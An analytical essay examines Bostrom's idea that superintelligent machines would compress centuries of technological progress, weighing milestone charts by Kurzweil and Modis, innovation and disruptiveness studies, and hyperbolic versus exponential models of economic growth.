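# The telescoping of the future: Bostrom's idea of compressed technological progress and what it means for planning

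## What does Bostrom mean by a telescoping of the future?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that once machines do the inventing, technologies that human researchers would have reached over centuries or millennia will arrive close together. He calls this the telescoping of the future. The timeline would shorten much as a pocket telescope does when its tubes slide into one another. Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, and wrote *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a book on the risks of machines that outthink people. By superintelligence he means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

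The phrase comes from a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015). Bostrom said that machine intelligence is the last invention humanity will ever need to make. Machines would then be better at inventing than people, and they would do it "on digital timescales", which means "basically a telescoping of the future". He said a superintelligence could develop, "and possibly quite rapidly", all the technologies that people might have developed "in the fullness of time", such as cures for aging, space colonization, self-replicating nanobots (microscopic robots that copy themselves), and the uploading of minds into computers.

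That is nearly everything he says about telescoping in the talk. He gives no date or rate, and he hedges with "could" and "possibly". Most of the reasoning comes in the eight minutes before.

### The argument that leads up to the phrase

Bostrom begins by scaling the Earth's history down to one year, which makes the human species ten minutes old and the industrial era two seconds old. On a planet 4.5 billion years old, two seconds represent a little under 300 years and ten minutes represent about 86,000, close to the 100,000 years he gives *Homo sapiens* in Fitch's interview *Letter from Utopia*. He then shows a graph of world economic output over the last 10,000 years, in which the line stays nearly flat and then rises almost vertically. The same graph appears in his book, where he describes the pattern as "a single 90° angle". He wants the audience to see that the present is an anomaly,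 though it feels normal.

Bostrom says technology was the proximate cause of the anomaly, and that changes in the brain made the technology possible. He shows pictures of Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 lexical tokens, and Ed Witten, a leading string theorist. Only 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so the differences between their brains can't be very complicated. Some fairly minor changes therefore took our ancestors from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles, and a further change in what he calls "the substrate of thinking" could have enormous consequences too. The talk depends on this inference about brains, which doesn't require the graph.

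Computers also have physical advantages over brains. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times, roughly five million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibers at 100 meters a second at best. In a computer they can approach the speed of light, 300 million meters a second, or roughly three million times as fast. A brain has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse.

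Bostrom offers these ratios as evidence about the ultimate limits of information processing in the two materials, not as a forecast of how much faster machines will invent. A transistor does far less in one switch than a neuron does in one firing, and inventing involves much besides thinking. If invention as a whole ran a million times faster, a century's worth would take about 53 minutes, and Bostrom doesn't claim that. The comparison supports the weaker claim that human thinking speed is far below the maximum.

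### Two claims that people run together

Bostrom's claim is conditional. If machines come to do research better and faster than people, progress will be greatly compressed, whatever the past pattern was. Because of the talk's opening, a listener could easily mistake this for the older, historical claim that the intervals between major technological advances have been getting shorter. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 years before them.

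Bostrom's phrase refers to the conditional claim that if inventors become faster and better, invention will speed up. He doesn't extrapolate the output curve in the passage, and his inference doesn't depend on that graph or on his comparison of Earth's history to a single year. The graph and the comparison do lend the claim modest support, because they show that the pace of change has differed enormously between ages, so another change of pace isn't absurd on its face.

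The claim that progress has accelerated could be true without the claim that machines will compress future progress, and vice versa. Suppose the gaps between advances did shrink for 10,000 years, because populations grew and each generation had more inventors. If machines took over the research but a drug trial still lasted several years and a power station still took a decade to build, the compression would not come. Or suppose historians establish that major advances have arrived at an even rate since 1800, or have slowed since 1970. Machines that did a year's research in a week would still compress the future. A slowdown might even strengthen the case for machines, if a shortage of able researchers had caused it.

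So evidence about past technological progress, such as a chart of inventions from the plow to the steam engine, is mostly not evidence about how fast machines will do research. Tests of machine researchers, likewise, are not evidence about that history.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) drew a similar line when he sorted ideas about the "singularity", a loose term for a technological break in history, into three schools that he called logically distinct. One believes in accelerating change. Another expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by machines improving machines. The third holds that people cannot predict what minds smarter than their own will do. He thought the schools' core claims supported one another but their strong versions contradicted one another. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to 2099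 assumes that smarter-than-human machines will not change the trend, which anyone who expects an intelligence explosion denies. A smooth continuation of the historical trend and a telescoping of the future are therefore rival forecasts for the period after such machines arrive.

### From Good's machine to "millennia away"

The idea is about fifty years older than the phrase and goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the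 last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom repeats this claim almost word for word in his talk but leaves out the condition. His book keeps it, as an extract on Bookmate shows.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote about machines that build machines, and in the abstract he declined to guess what principles the later machines would use. His argument covers medicine and spaceflight only by implication, since they too depend on intellectual work. He also thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect his argument about what would follow if such a machine were built.

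Bostrom's first treatment had the same narrow focus. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) asked how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, and gave several reasons for thinking it short. AIs would help to build better AIs, funding would surge, and one AI could copy a skill from another without repeating the training. Even if nobody improved the software, the hardware would keep getting faster. With processors doubling in speed every 18 months, a human-level AI would think about a thousand times as fast after fifteen years. He called the result "weak superintelligence", a mind with roughly human abilities and much greater speed. He told Fitch that a machine able to do everything people can do, only much faster, would already reshape the world.

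Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence excludes the scientific community because a community isn't an intellect. This complicates the comparison, since communities do most of today's inventing. A single machine somewhat cleverer than the best living scientist would not outpace millions of scientists unless it were very fast or there were a great many copies of it.

Twelve years later, Bostrom added the point about copies and the missing premise about technology in general, when the online magazine *Edge* asked its contributors what would change everything. In his short answer, *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) argued that every invention and theory so far has had to pass through the human intellect, and that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. Machines could lift that limit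 because they would run faster and each new copy could start with everything its predecessors had learned. A superintelligence could then quickly develop "all sorts of theoretically possible technologies", among them molecular manufacturing, medical nanotechnology, uploading, lifelike virtual realities, self-replicating space probes and "weapons of all kinds". This answer contains the whole idea of a telescoping of the future six years before the talk, though it doesn't use the phrase, and it lists weapons, which the talk leaves out.

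Bostrom's premise that brain power is "arguably" the chief limit on progress today could well be true. But chemists call the slowest step of a reaction rate-limiting because it sets the speed of the whole, and speeding up that step helps only until the next-slowest step becomes the limit. Similarly, if machines removed the limit of brain power, progress might run only two or three times faster before experiments or construction held it back. The conditional claim therefore also requires that the other possible limits allow much faster progress, and neither the *Edge* answer nor the talk gives a reason to think they do.

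In the same answer he says that the transition to superintelligence would be pivotal whether it came abruptly or gradually. Telescoping therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion that runs its course in weeks, although one would sharpen it. (How fast such a takeoff would go is a separate question, to which he gives a separate analysis.)

Bostrom puts the idea most boldly in an undated quotation published by the entrepreneur Vikas Shah. He says that superintelligence could realize the whole range of physically possible technologies "in short order", and that developments that "once seemed millennia away" could arrive soon after the transition. This gives a rough idea of how long a stretch of future he has in mind, though he says only that such compression could happen.

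Over the same years, his view of when the "if" might come true has changed. In 2009 he wrote that human-level machine intelligence did not seem imminent. In the talk, he cited a survey of AI experts whose median date for a 50 percent chance of it was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. By August 2026, he was calling the birth of superintelligence "presumably not very far off" on the front page of his website.

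### What there is to compress

Right after the telescoping passage, Bostrom refers to a superintelligence with "such technological maturity". Technological maturity is the state a civilization reaches when it has developed nearly all the useful technologies that physics permits. The definition does not specify a date, and an article in The Independent on his more recent work places the state "years or millennia away". *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers how people would live if the transition went well and human labor became obsolete.

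In Bostrom's telescoping, the period that gets shorter is the time people would have needed to reach technological maturity by themselves, working through the stock of possible technologies. He therefore has to assume that they would in fact have worked through most of it. In the talk he gives this assumption half a sentence and qualifies it with "maybe". It fits a broader view of his. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for the *New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) quotes him as saying that the very long-term future "may be relatively easy to predict". That would be a strange claim unless one thinks that the destination is more or less fixed and only the route and the timetable are open.

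The idea assumes that people would eventually have developed the same technologies without superintelligence, which may be true of some technologies and false of others. Mind uploading, for example, may be impossible with any technology, in which case no superintelligence will achieve it either. Perhaps people would have achieved it by the year 2800, and a machine that does it in 2060 has brought it forward by 740 years. Or perhaps people would never have achieved it, because it was too hard for them, they banned it, or their civilization collapsed first. In that case, a machine that did it would have added a technology to the future rather than made one arrive sooner.

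For someone who has to prepare for mind uploading, the last two cases are equivalent, because in both it has arrived sooner than expected. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to measure compression, which requires comparing the actual date of arrival with the date when people would have developed the technology without the machine. Nobody can observe the second date, so any figure for how many years of progress a machine has saved includes a guess.

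### Exponential, hyperbolic and compressed

When Fitch asked about "exponentialized leaps" in his thinking, Bostrom replied that he tends not to use the word "exponential", because the word refers to a specific pattern of growth and people now use it to mean "fast", which muddles the thinking. He is right that this is confusing, because exponential growth can be slow. A quantity that grows by a tenth of a percent a year grows exponentially but takes almost 700 years to double.

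Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The simplest case is a quantity *x* whose yearly increase is proportional to *x*². If *x* starts at 1 and first doubles after 20 years, then after *t* years it equals 1/(1 − *t*/40). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *x* approaches infinity as *t* approaches 40. No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth must stop following the formula before then.

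The compression factor is the number of years that progress would have taken at the old pace, divided by the number of calendar years it takes. If a century of progress happens in a decade, the factor is ten. The table uses a steady doubling every 20 years as the old pace and compares the hyperbolic curve with it.

| Doubling | Exponential: years taken (running total) | Hyperbolic: years taken (running total) | Compression factor during this doubling |
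|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 (20) | 20 (20) | 1 |
| 2nd | 20 (40) | 10 (30) | 2 |
| 3rd | 20 (60) | 5 (35) | 4 |
| 4th | 20 (80) | 2.5 (37.5) | 8 |
| 5th | 20 (100) | 1.25 (38.75) | 16 |

Over all five doublings, a century of progress fits into 38.75 years, an average compression factor of only 2.6. This average understates the compression at the very end, where most of it occurs.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on the website of the research organization Forethought, describes a neglected class of such curves. According to the paper, growth that does head for infinity at a fixed date must meet a demanding condition, which is that the time needed to complete the feedback loop, from one generation of machines to the next, shrinks rapidly toward zero.

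Telescoping does not require any of these accelerating curves. Suppose progress doubles every 20 years until machines take over research, and every two years from then on. Growth is exponential both before and after the change, and the compression factor stays at ten. A thousand years of progress at the old pace then takes a century, and the growth curve never becomes vertical.

The same definitions show that the graph with the right angle can't distinguish a steady growth rate from a rising one. Any exponential looks like a flat line with a spike at the end when it is drawn on an ordinary scale over a long enough period. Something that grew by exactly 1 percent a year for 10,000 years would gain 63 percent of its final height in the last century.

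It is also not obvious what counts as a shrinking interval. Under the steady 20-year doubling, a quantity takes 20 years to rise from 1 to 2, a little under 12 to rise from 2 to 3, and just over 8 to rise from 3 to 4. The intervals in the same data therefore shrink if they are measured by equal additions but stay constant if they are measured by doublings.

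## Have the gaps between major inventions been shrinking?

Defenders of the historical claim usually avoid choosing between additions and doublings by counting events. They list major advances, measure the time from each one to the next, and plot that gap against the age of the earlier advance. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number by ten. The points would lie along a flat line if major advances had arrived at an even rate, and along a line that falls toward the present if the gaps have shrunk. A slope of one means that the gap is always the same fraction of the earlier advance's age. For example, the next advance might come 5,000 years after one made 10,000 years ago, and 50 years after one made 100 years ago.

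The inventor Ray Kurzweil made such charts famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One, "Countdown to Singularity", shows events he selected himself. Another shows fifteen lists of key events, which he took largely from the physicist Theodore Modis's collection. In both, the points fall near a straight line over billions of years. Modis thinks the same kind of data indicates a slowdown.

### Two curves through the same milestones

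Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 302 events from thirteen lists and grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones. The first is the Big Bang and the last is the Internet together with the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. He wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. Nobody can measure that directly, so he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then a constant divided by the gap that follows it, so the curves he fitted to complexity depend only on the gaps.

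He fitted two curves, an exponential and a logistic. On the exponential curve, each gap is a little less than half as long as the one before. On the logistic curve, accumulated complexity follows an S shape, so the gaps shrink for a long time, reach a minimum and then lengthen. The logistic curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential, but these figures rule out neither curve, and he warned that his error estimates left out several sources of uncertainty. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, notes that the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point, so the logistic curve's advantage depends largely on that point.

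The name "exponential" is misleading here, because the curve is exponential in the number of the milestone and not in calendar time. The predicted gaps run 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, and however many of them one adds up, the total never passes about 25 years. Infinitely many milestones would therefore have to arrive before a fixed date, which is hyperbolic growth. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reads Kurzweil's countdown chart in the same way. The two curves gave these dates for the milestones after the Internet:

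| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

(The 2002 paper gave 2038, 2083 and 2152 for the first three logistic dates. The gaps are the same, but there he counted them from 2000 instead of from the last milestone.)

The exponential curve has not matched the recent pace of milestones. Modis (2012) pointed out that it implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. By his own count, there has been one since 1995. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) identifies it as the emergence of AI, dates it to 2023, and ranks it with the Internet. Others might add the smartphone or gene editing, but no reasonable count comes close to what the curve predicted.

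The logistic curve did better, but it put the milestone in 2033, ten years after AI arrived in 2023. Modis deserves credit for naming AI in advance as a candidate for that milestone. His distinctive claim is that the gaps will now lengthen, which hasn't happened yet. In his latest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), the last three gaps are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest of all. He expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, 27 to 29 years after the last, and the one after that between 2085 and 2092. Only that later gap would be clearly longer, so the test of his slowdown is still about sixty years away. He also chooses which events count as milestones, so the test wouldn't be independent.

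The dates also differ between the two sets. The domestication of fire is dated to 325,000 years ago in the older set and 700,000 in the newer one. The date for agriculture changed from 19,200 years ago to about 10,000. Modis now calls the method a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure, which seems right.

### What a list maker's habits can do

The main objection to the milestone charts is that people remember recent events better and divide them more finely. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), illustrates this with somebody living in 1600, who would have named as many earth-shattering events in the previous century as we would in ours. A list maker today reduces those earlier events to "the Reformation" but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet separately.

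The post then derives the straight line from this habit alone. Suppose that people have made one major invention every ten years for 100,000 years, with no acceleration. A list maker wants a timeline that covers the whole period and still includes something recent, so she picks one event per step on a logarithmic scale. She takes one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000 years ago, and so on down to 10 years ago.

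| Chosen event (years ago) | Gap to the next chosen event | Gap divided by age | Inventions made during the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 years | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 years | 0.9 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 900 years | 0.9 | 90 |
| 100 | 90 years | 0.9 | 9 |

On Kurzweil's axes, these four points form a straight line with a slope of one. The gaps shrink a thousandfold even though inventions came at a constant rate. If each chosen event is *r* times as old as the next, the gap between them equals the older event's age times (1 − 1/*r*). Choosing a different constant *r* therefore moves the line up or down but leaves its slope at one.

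Real lists look much like this. In Modis's latest one, between the domestication of fire and the milestone that groups nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, each entry is on average 2.4 times as old as the next. The ratio stays between 1.8 and 4, while the ages shrink from 700,000 years to 51. To pool the original thirteen lists, Modis sorted the 302 events into time buckets that grew logarithmically wider toward the past, chose the buckets so that each would hold one cluster, and turned each cluster into a milestone. This procedure comes close to guaranteeing milestones that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

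The same habit might also explain the slowdown at the recent end. People don't put events from the past week on a list with the invention of writing, so a list spaced at even logarithmic steps has to stop somewhere, probably at events several years old. Near that point, the gaps can't keep shrinking in proportion. The bend that led Modis to prefer the logistic curve is therefore weak evidence of a peak, for much the same reason that the straight part is weak evidence of acceleration.

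The blogger Kevin Drum noticed another oddity of the straight line in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005). If the gap is proportional to the time before the present, it reaches zero at the present, whenever that is. Drum asked why Kurzweil put the singularity forty years off when the countdown chart showed it as imminent. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) reports that, by Drum's extrapolation, there should have been about one major innovation a week by then. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes. He is right, but this means that the chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" can't be used to predict when the singularity will happen. His date of about 2045 has to come from other trends, such as the growth of computing power.

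### Does it help that the lists agree?

Kurzweil and Modis both answer the charge of bias by arguing that thirteen or fifteen compilers with different interests would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Modis also tried his method on thirteen evolutionary transitions compiled by Richard Coren and found a logistic curve with its midpoint around 1860, compared with his own midpoint of 1990. He described the agreement as both exceptionally good and fortuitous.

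Agreement between lists is good evidence that the shrinking gaps don't come from one compiler's quirks. If Carl Sagan's list were the only one to show them, his choices might explain the pattern. But agreement doesn't rule out a bias that all the compilers share. They were all looking back from roughly the same moment, so they may all have given too much weight to recent events.

The lists are also less independent than their number suggests. Kurzweil's fifteen come largely from Modis's collection, and Modis himself supplied exact dates for several of them, including Sagan's and the one from the American Museum of Natural History. Only two of the thirteen compilers, one of them Modis, set out to name the most significant milestones. Only Sagan and Modis covered the twentieth century, and Modis complained that Sagan seemed to be filling his calendar one interval at a time. The 2002 result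 therefore depends heavily on Modis's choices for the most recent period, where the two curves diverge. The 2025 update adds 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which was trained on the same body of human writing. Modis also wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates for that update. Besides an earlier list from the biochemist Paul Boyer, he credits contributions from two laureates, who each saw a draft and suggested one or two additions.

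Modis raised the memory objection himself in 2012, despite the protests of the book's editor. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he wondered whether anybody would remember it in a thousand years. He answers that the very greatest milestones are remembered, and that the shape of his curves depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything that important.

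This accounts for forgotten inventions but not for separate inventions merged into one milestone. The telephone, the car, the airplane and radio are all well remembered, yet they fall within a single milestone dated to about 1900, a cluster of nineteen entries that extends to the First World War. Printing and the scientific method share another. Splitting these clusters as finely as people split the last fifty years would produce different gaps and a different curve. The difficulty is that no division, including the finer one, is the correct one.

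Answering this would need lists of major inventions compiled in different centuries, not more lists from the present. If the pattern comes from a habit of listing more recent events, a scholar writing in 1700 would have listed events that cluster toward 1700. If the acceleration is real, old and new lists should show similar gaps between major advances in the period they both cover.

### Measures that rely less on memory

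A much longer list reduces the problem, because the compiler no longer has to choose one event to stand for a whole age. The physicist Jonathan Huebner tried this in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He took more than 7,000 events from a published chronology of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population at the time. Innovation per head rose until about 1873 and has fallen since. He found that American patents per head of the country's population followed a similar pattern, peaking around 1915.

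Huebner's and Kurzweil's results could both be right, because Huebner measures inventions per head, while the gaps between inventions depend on the total. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the rate per head could fall by three quarters and the world would still produce more inventions each year than before. The rate per head measures how much invention the world gets from its people, which bears on the related finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Huebner's counts also depend on what the compiler of a chronology chose to include. If the compiler gives each decade roughly the same space, the count per head will fall simply because the population grows.

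The futurist John Smart replied in the same journal with *Measuring Innovation in an Accelerating World* (2005). He argued that such a count includes only the innovations people notice, while more and more innovation takes place inside machines and technical systems, where few people see it. A new phone, for example, contains thousands of improvements in chips, software and materials that no chronology will mention. His argument is plausible and casts doubt on the decline Huebner reported, but it doesn't establish an acceleration. That would require measuring the hidden innovation, and if it is too hidden to measure, the claim can't be tested.

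Economists have measured how long a technology takes to spread, which is more definite than the gap between major inventions. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn followed 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. For anyone preparing for the effects of an invention, this shorter lag may matter more than the gap between inventions, but it doesn't show that the gap has shrunk, because inventions could spread faster without arriving more often. The data may also exaggerate how much the lag has shortened, because they stop in 2003. The longest lag they can record for a technology invented in 1983 is 20 years, and they record no lag for countries that hadn't adopted it by then, so the slow adopters missing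 from the figures are mostly those of recent technologies.

Another approach looks for sudden jumps. *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, examines about three dozen technological trends, including the size of ships, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It identifies ten events that each represented more than a century of progress, including the steamship *Great Eastern* and the atomic bomb. The bomb represented several thousand years of progress in explosive power per kilogram.

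In this report's terms, these are cases of extreme compression along a single measure. They show that such compression has happened without superintelligence. They don't show whether it's becoming more common, because the researchers looked for trends in which they suspected a jump. A jump in one measure also didn't usually bring jumps in others. For example, explosives made millennia's worth of progress in 1945 without a similar jump in bridges or medicines.

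### The dispute over disruptive papers and patents

The measure that has drawn the most attention is based on citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents, and concluded that both had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They call a paper disruptive if it makes earlier work obsolete and consolidating if it builds on that work.

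They measured this with the CD index, which is based on what later authors cite, usually over five years. The idea is that if a paper supersedes the earlier work in its field, later authors stop citing that work. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*), which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if *F* is 10, *B* is 4 and *R* is 6, the index is 6/20, or 0.3.

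The formula is unreliable for papers with no references. Nobody can cite references that don't exist, so *B* and *R* are both zero and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with perfect scores in the 2023 study's data. A bug in a plotting program had left them out of the study's charts, but not its averages. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. The researchers then checked the original documents of 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some. Such errors are more common in older records, so on this view the apparent decline reflects improved record-keeping.

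Park, Leahey and Funk, the original team, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the critics had drawn their sample from an inferior database, SciSciNet. Of the 100 papers, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, the database behind the main result, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. By the team's account, about a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including obituaries, children's books and 456 *For Dummies* guides. The team also ran the critics' statistical model, which explicitly allows for missing references, and still found a decline. Between 1945 and 2010, a paper's predicted disruptiveness score fell by 0.082, roughly the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

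I think both sides have a point, judging by the sizes of the effects. In an early version of the original study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), papers from 1959 already scored about 0.16 lower than papers from 1945, and nearly all of that drop came before 1955. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that accounting for missing references removes at least half of the decline, but not all of it.

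Another criticism would apply even if the data were perfect, because reference lists have grown much longer over the last half century. The more references a paper has, the more likely later authors are to cite one of them, and each such citation lowers the paper's score. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) therefore concludes that the index is unsuitable for comparing different periods. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes a later reanalysis by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, who claim that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

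*Nature* published the critique by Holst's team on August 12, 2026, nearly three years after they had submitted it, along with a reply by Park's team. Neither side has changed its position much. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, says that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected, but adds that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. The published title is milder than the university's statement. It says that the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, whereas the 2024 wording called them "the hidden drivers". INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, says that the decline holds every time and that more than 100 independent studies support it.

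*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) inventories 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors, so it's hardly a neutral survey. Many of the studies also share the same index or databases, so a single flaw could affect many of their results. The more useful studies don't rely on citations. One used the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. The inventory also lists exceptions, including a rise in AI research after 2014 and a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008. I think a modest decline in the average is more likely than not, but I wouldn't put much weight on estimates of its size.

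The outcome of this dispute matters little for the question about gaps, because the index describes the average paper and the number of papers has grown enormously. One study in the inventory covers 41 million papers and finds that the share of disruptive ones fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same. If that's right, highly disruptive work arrived at a steady rate over that period, and the gaps neither shrank nor grew.

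### How far back the acceleration is secure

Over very long stretches of time, the gaps have surely shrunk. Humans and their ancestors made stone hand axes to much the same pattern for more than a million years. Many inventions in wood and fiber from that period must have rotted away without a trace, and the people who compile milestone lists no doubt merge what remains into fewer entries. But no amount of merging could hide anything close to the number of inventions made in the twentieth century, so the lists are good enough for this rough comparison.

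Lists of major inventions are not good enough to show whether the gaps have shrunk over the last few centuries, which is the period people want to use them for. Because of how people compile these lists, a steady rate of invention produces the same line on a chart as a real acceleration, and the accelerating curve has already failed its one checkable forecast. Kurzweil's charts therefore don't support the idea that machines will compress the future, though the idea could still be right if the charts are wrong. For most of history, population and economic output are probably the best evidence, because measuring them doesn't require anyone to decide which inventions were major.

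## Does economic history show accelerating growth?

Estimates of population and output leave little doubt that the world economy grows far faster today than it did in 1500 or in 5000 BC, but how it sped up is less clear. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* describes two possibilities. Growth may have accelerated continuously, or a fundamentally new kind of growth may have emerged with the Industrial Revolution, in which case a still faster kind might follow. Extrapolated literally, the first pattern leads to infinite output around 2047 and the second to an economy that doubles every two weeks.

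### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into a few long eras of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) uses 54 estimates, going back to two million BC, of world product (the total value of what the world produces). In his model, a new way of producing things, or growth mode, starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows at its own fixed rate until it is larger than the old one and determines how fast the whole economy grows. Three growth modes fitted the estimates with an average error of 1.7 percent.

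| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

(The mode before hunting is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years.)

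Hanson's best fit gives the industrial mode the seemingly odd date of 2020 because it treats the last few centuries as one long transition from farming to industry. During this transition, the economy grows more slowly than it eventually will in the industrial mode, when it doubles every 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, world product was doubling about every 15 years.

He then asked what would happen if growth sped up again by a similar factor. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson concedes it's hard to see in much detail how the world could grow that fast, but he points out that people before the earlier transitions would have found the next era just as fantastic.

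The two-week estimate for the next doubling time is much less certain than it looks. A simpler version of the model, which adds up four exponential curves, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent. Its estimates range from under three weeks to four years. The date of the next transition is even less certain. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the transition should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. The extrapolation also rests on only three jumps in growth rate, one of which concerns animal brains rather than an economy.

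In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses Hanson's figures to say that another transition of the same magnitude as the earlier ones would have the world economy doubling about every two weeks. In his own comparison, human productive capacity in early prehistory took about a million years to grow enough to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. The same increase took two centuries by 5000 BC and takes ninety minutes today. But these are equal absolute increases, so the times would have shrunk even if the growth rate had never changed.

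Bostrom says in the same chapter that he doesn't place much weight on the pattern. He writes that the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

### The curve that reaches infinity

The rival reading is that the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, without distinct eras. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that they were partly joking. That date is now weeks away, but world population growth, which peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, had fallen by half by 2020.

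Their curve comes from a short equation. Let *Y* be the size of the population or the economy, and let *a* and *b* be constants:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by *Y* shows that the growth rate is aY^b. Growth is exponential if *b* is zero and hyperbolic if *b* is greater than zero. To solve the equation, collect the *Y* terms on one side and integrate from a starting size Y₀ at time zero:

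Y₀^(−b) − Y^(−b) = abt

Y = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

The expression in brackets shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at time T = 1/(abY₀^b). *Y* equals one divided by a power of that expression, so it becomes infinite at the same time. The starting growth rate, *g*, is aY₀^b, so the time left is 1/(bg). An exponential curve also rises without limit, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

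The solution also implies that each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, which is half as long when *b* is 1 and 68 percent as long when *b* is 0.55. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so with *b* at 0.55 the next four doublings would take 13, 8.9, 6.1 and 4.1 years, ending in about 2032, 2041, 2047 and 2051. Including the first 19 years, the doubling times never add up to more than 60 years. The economy would be a thousand times its 2019 size by 2059, and infinitely many more doublings would follow within a year.

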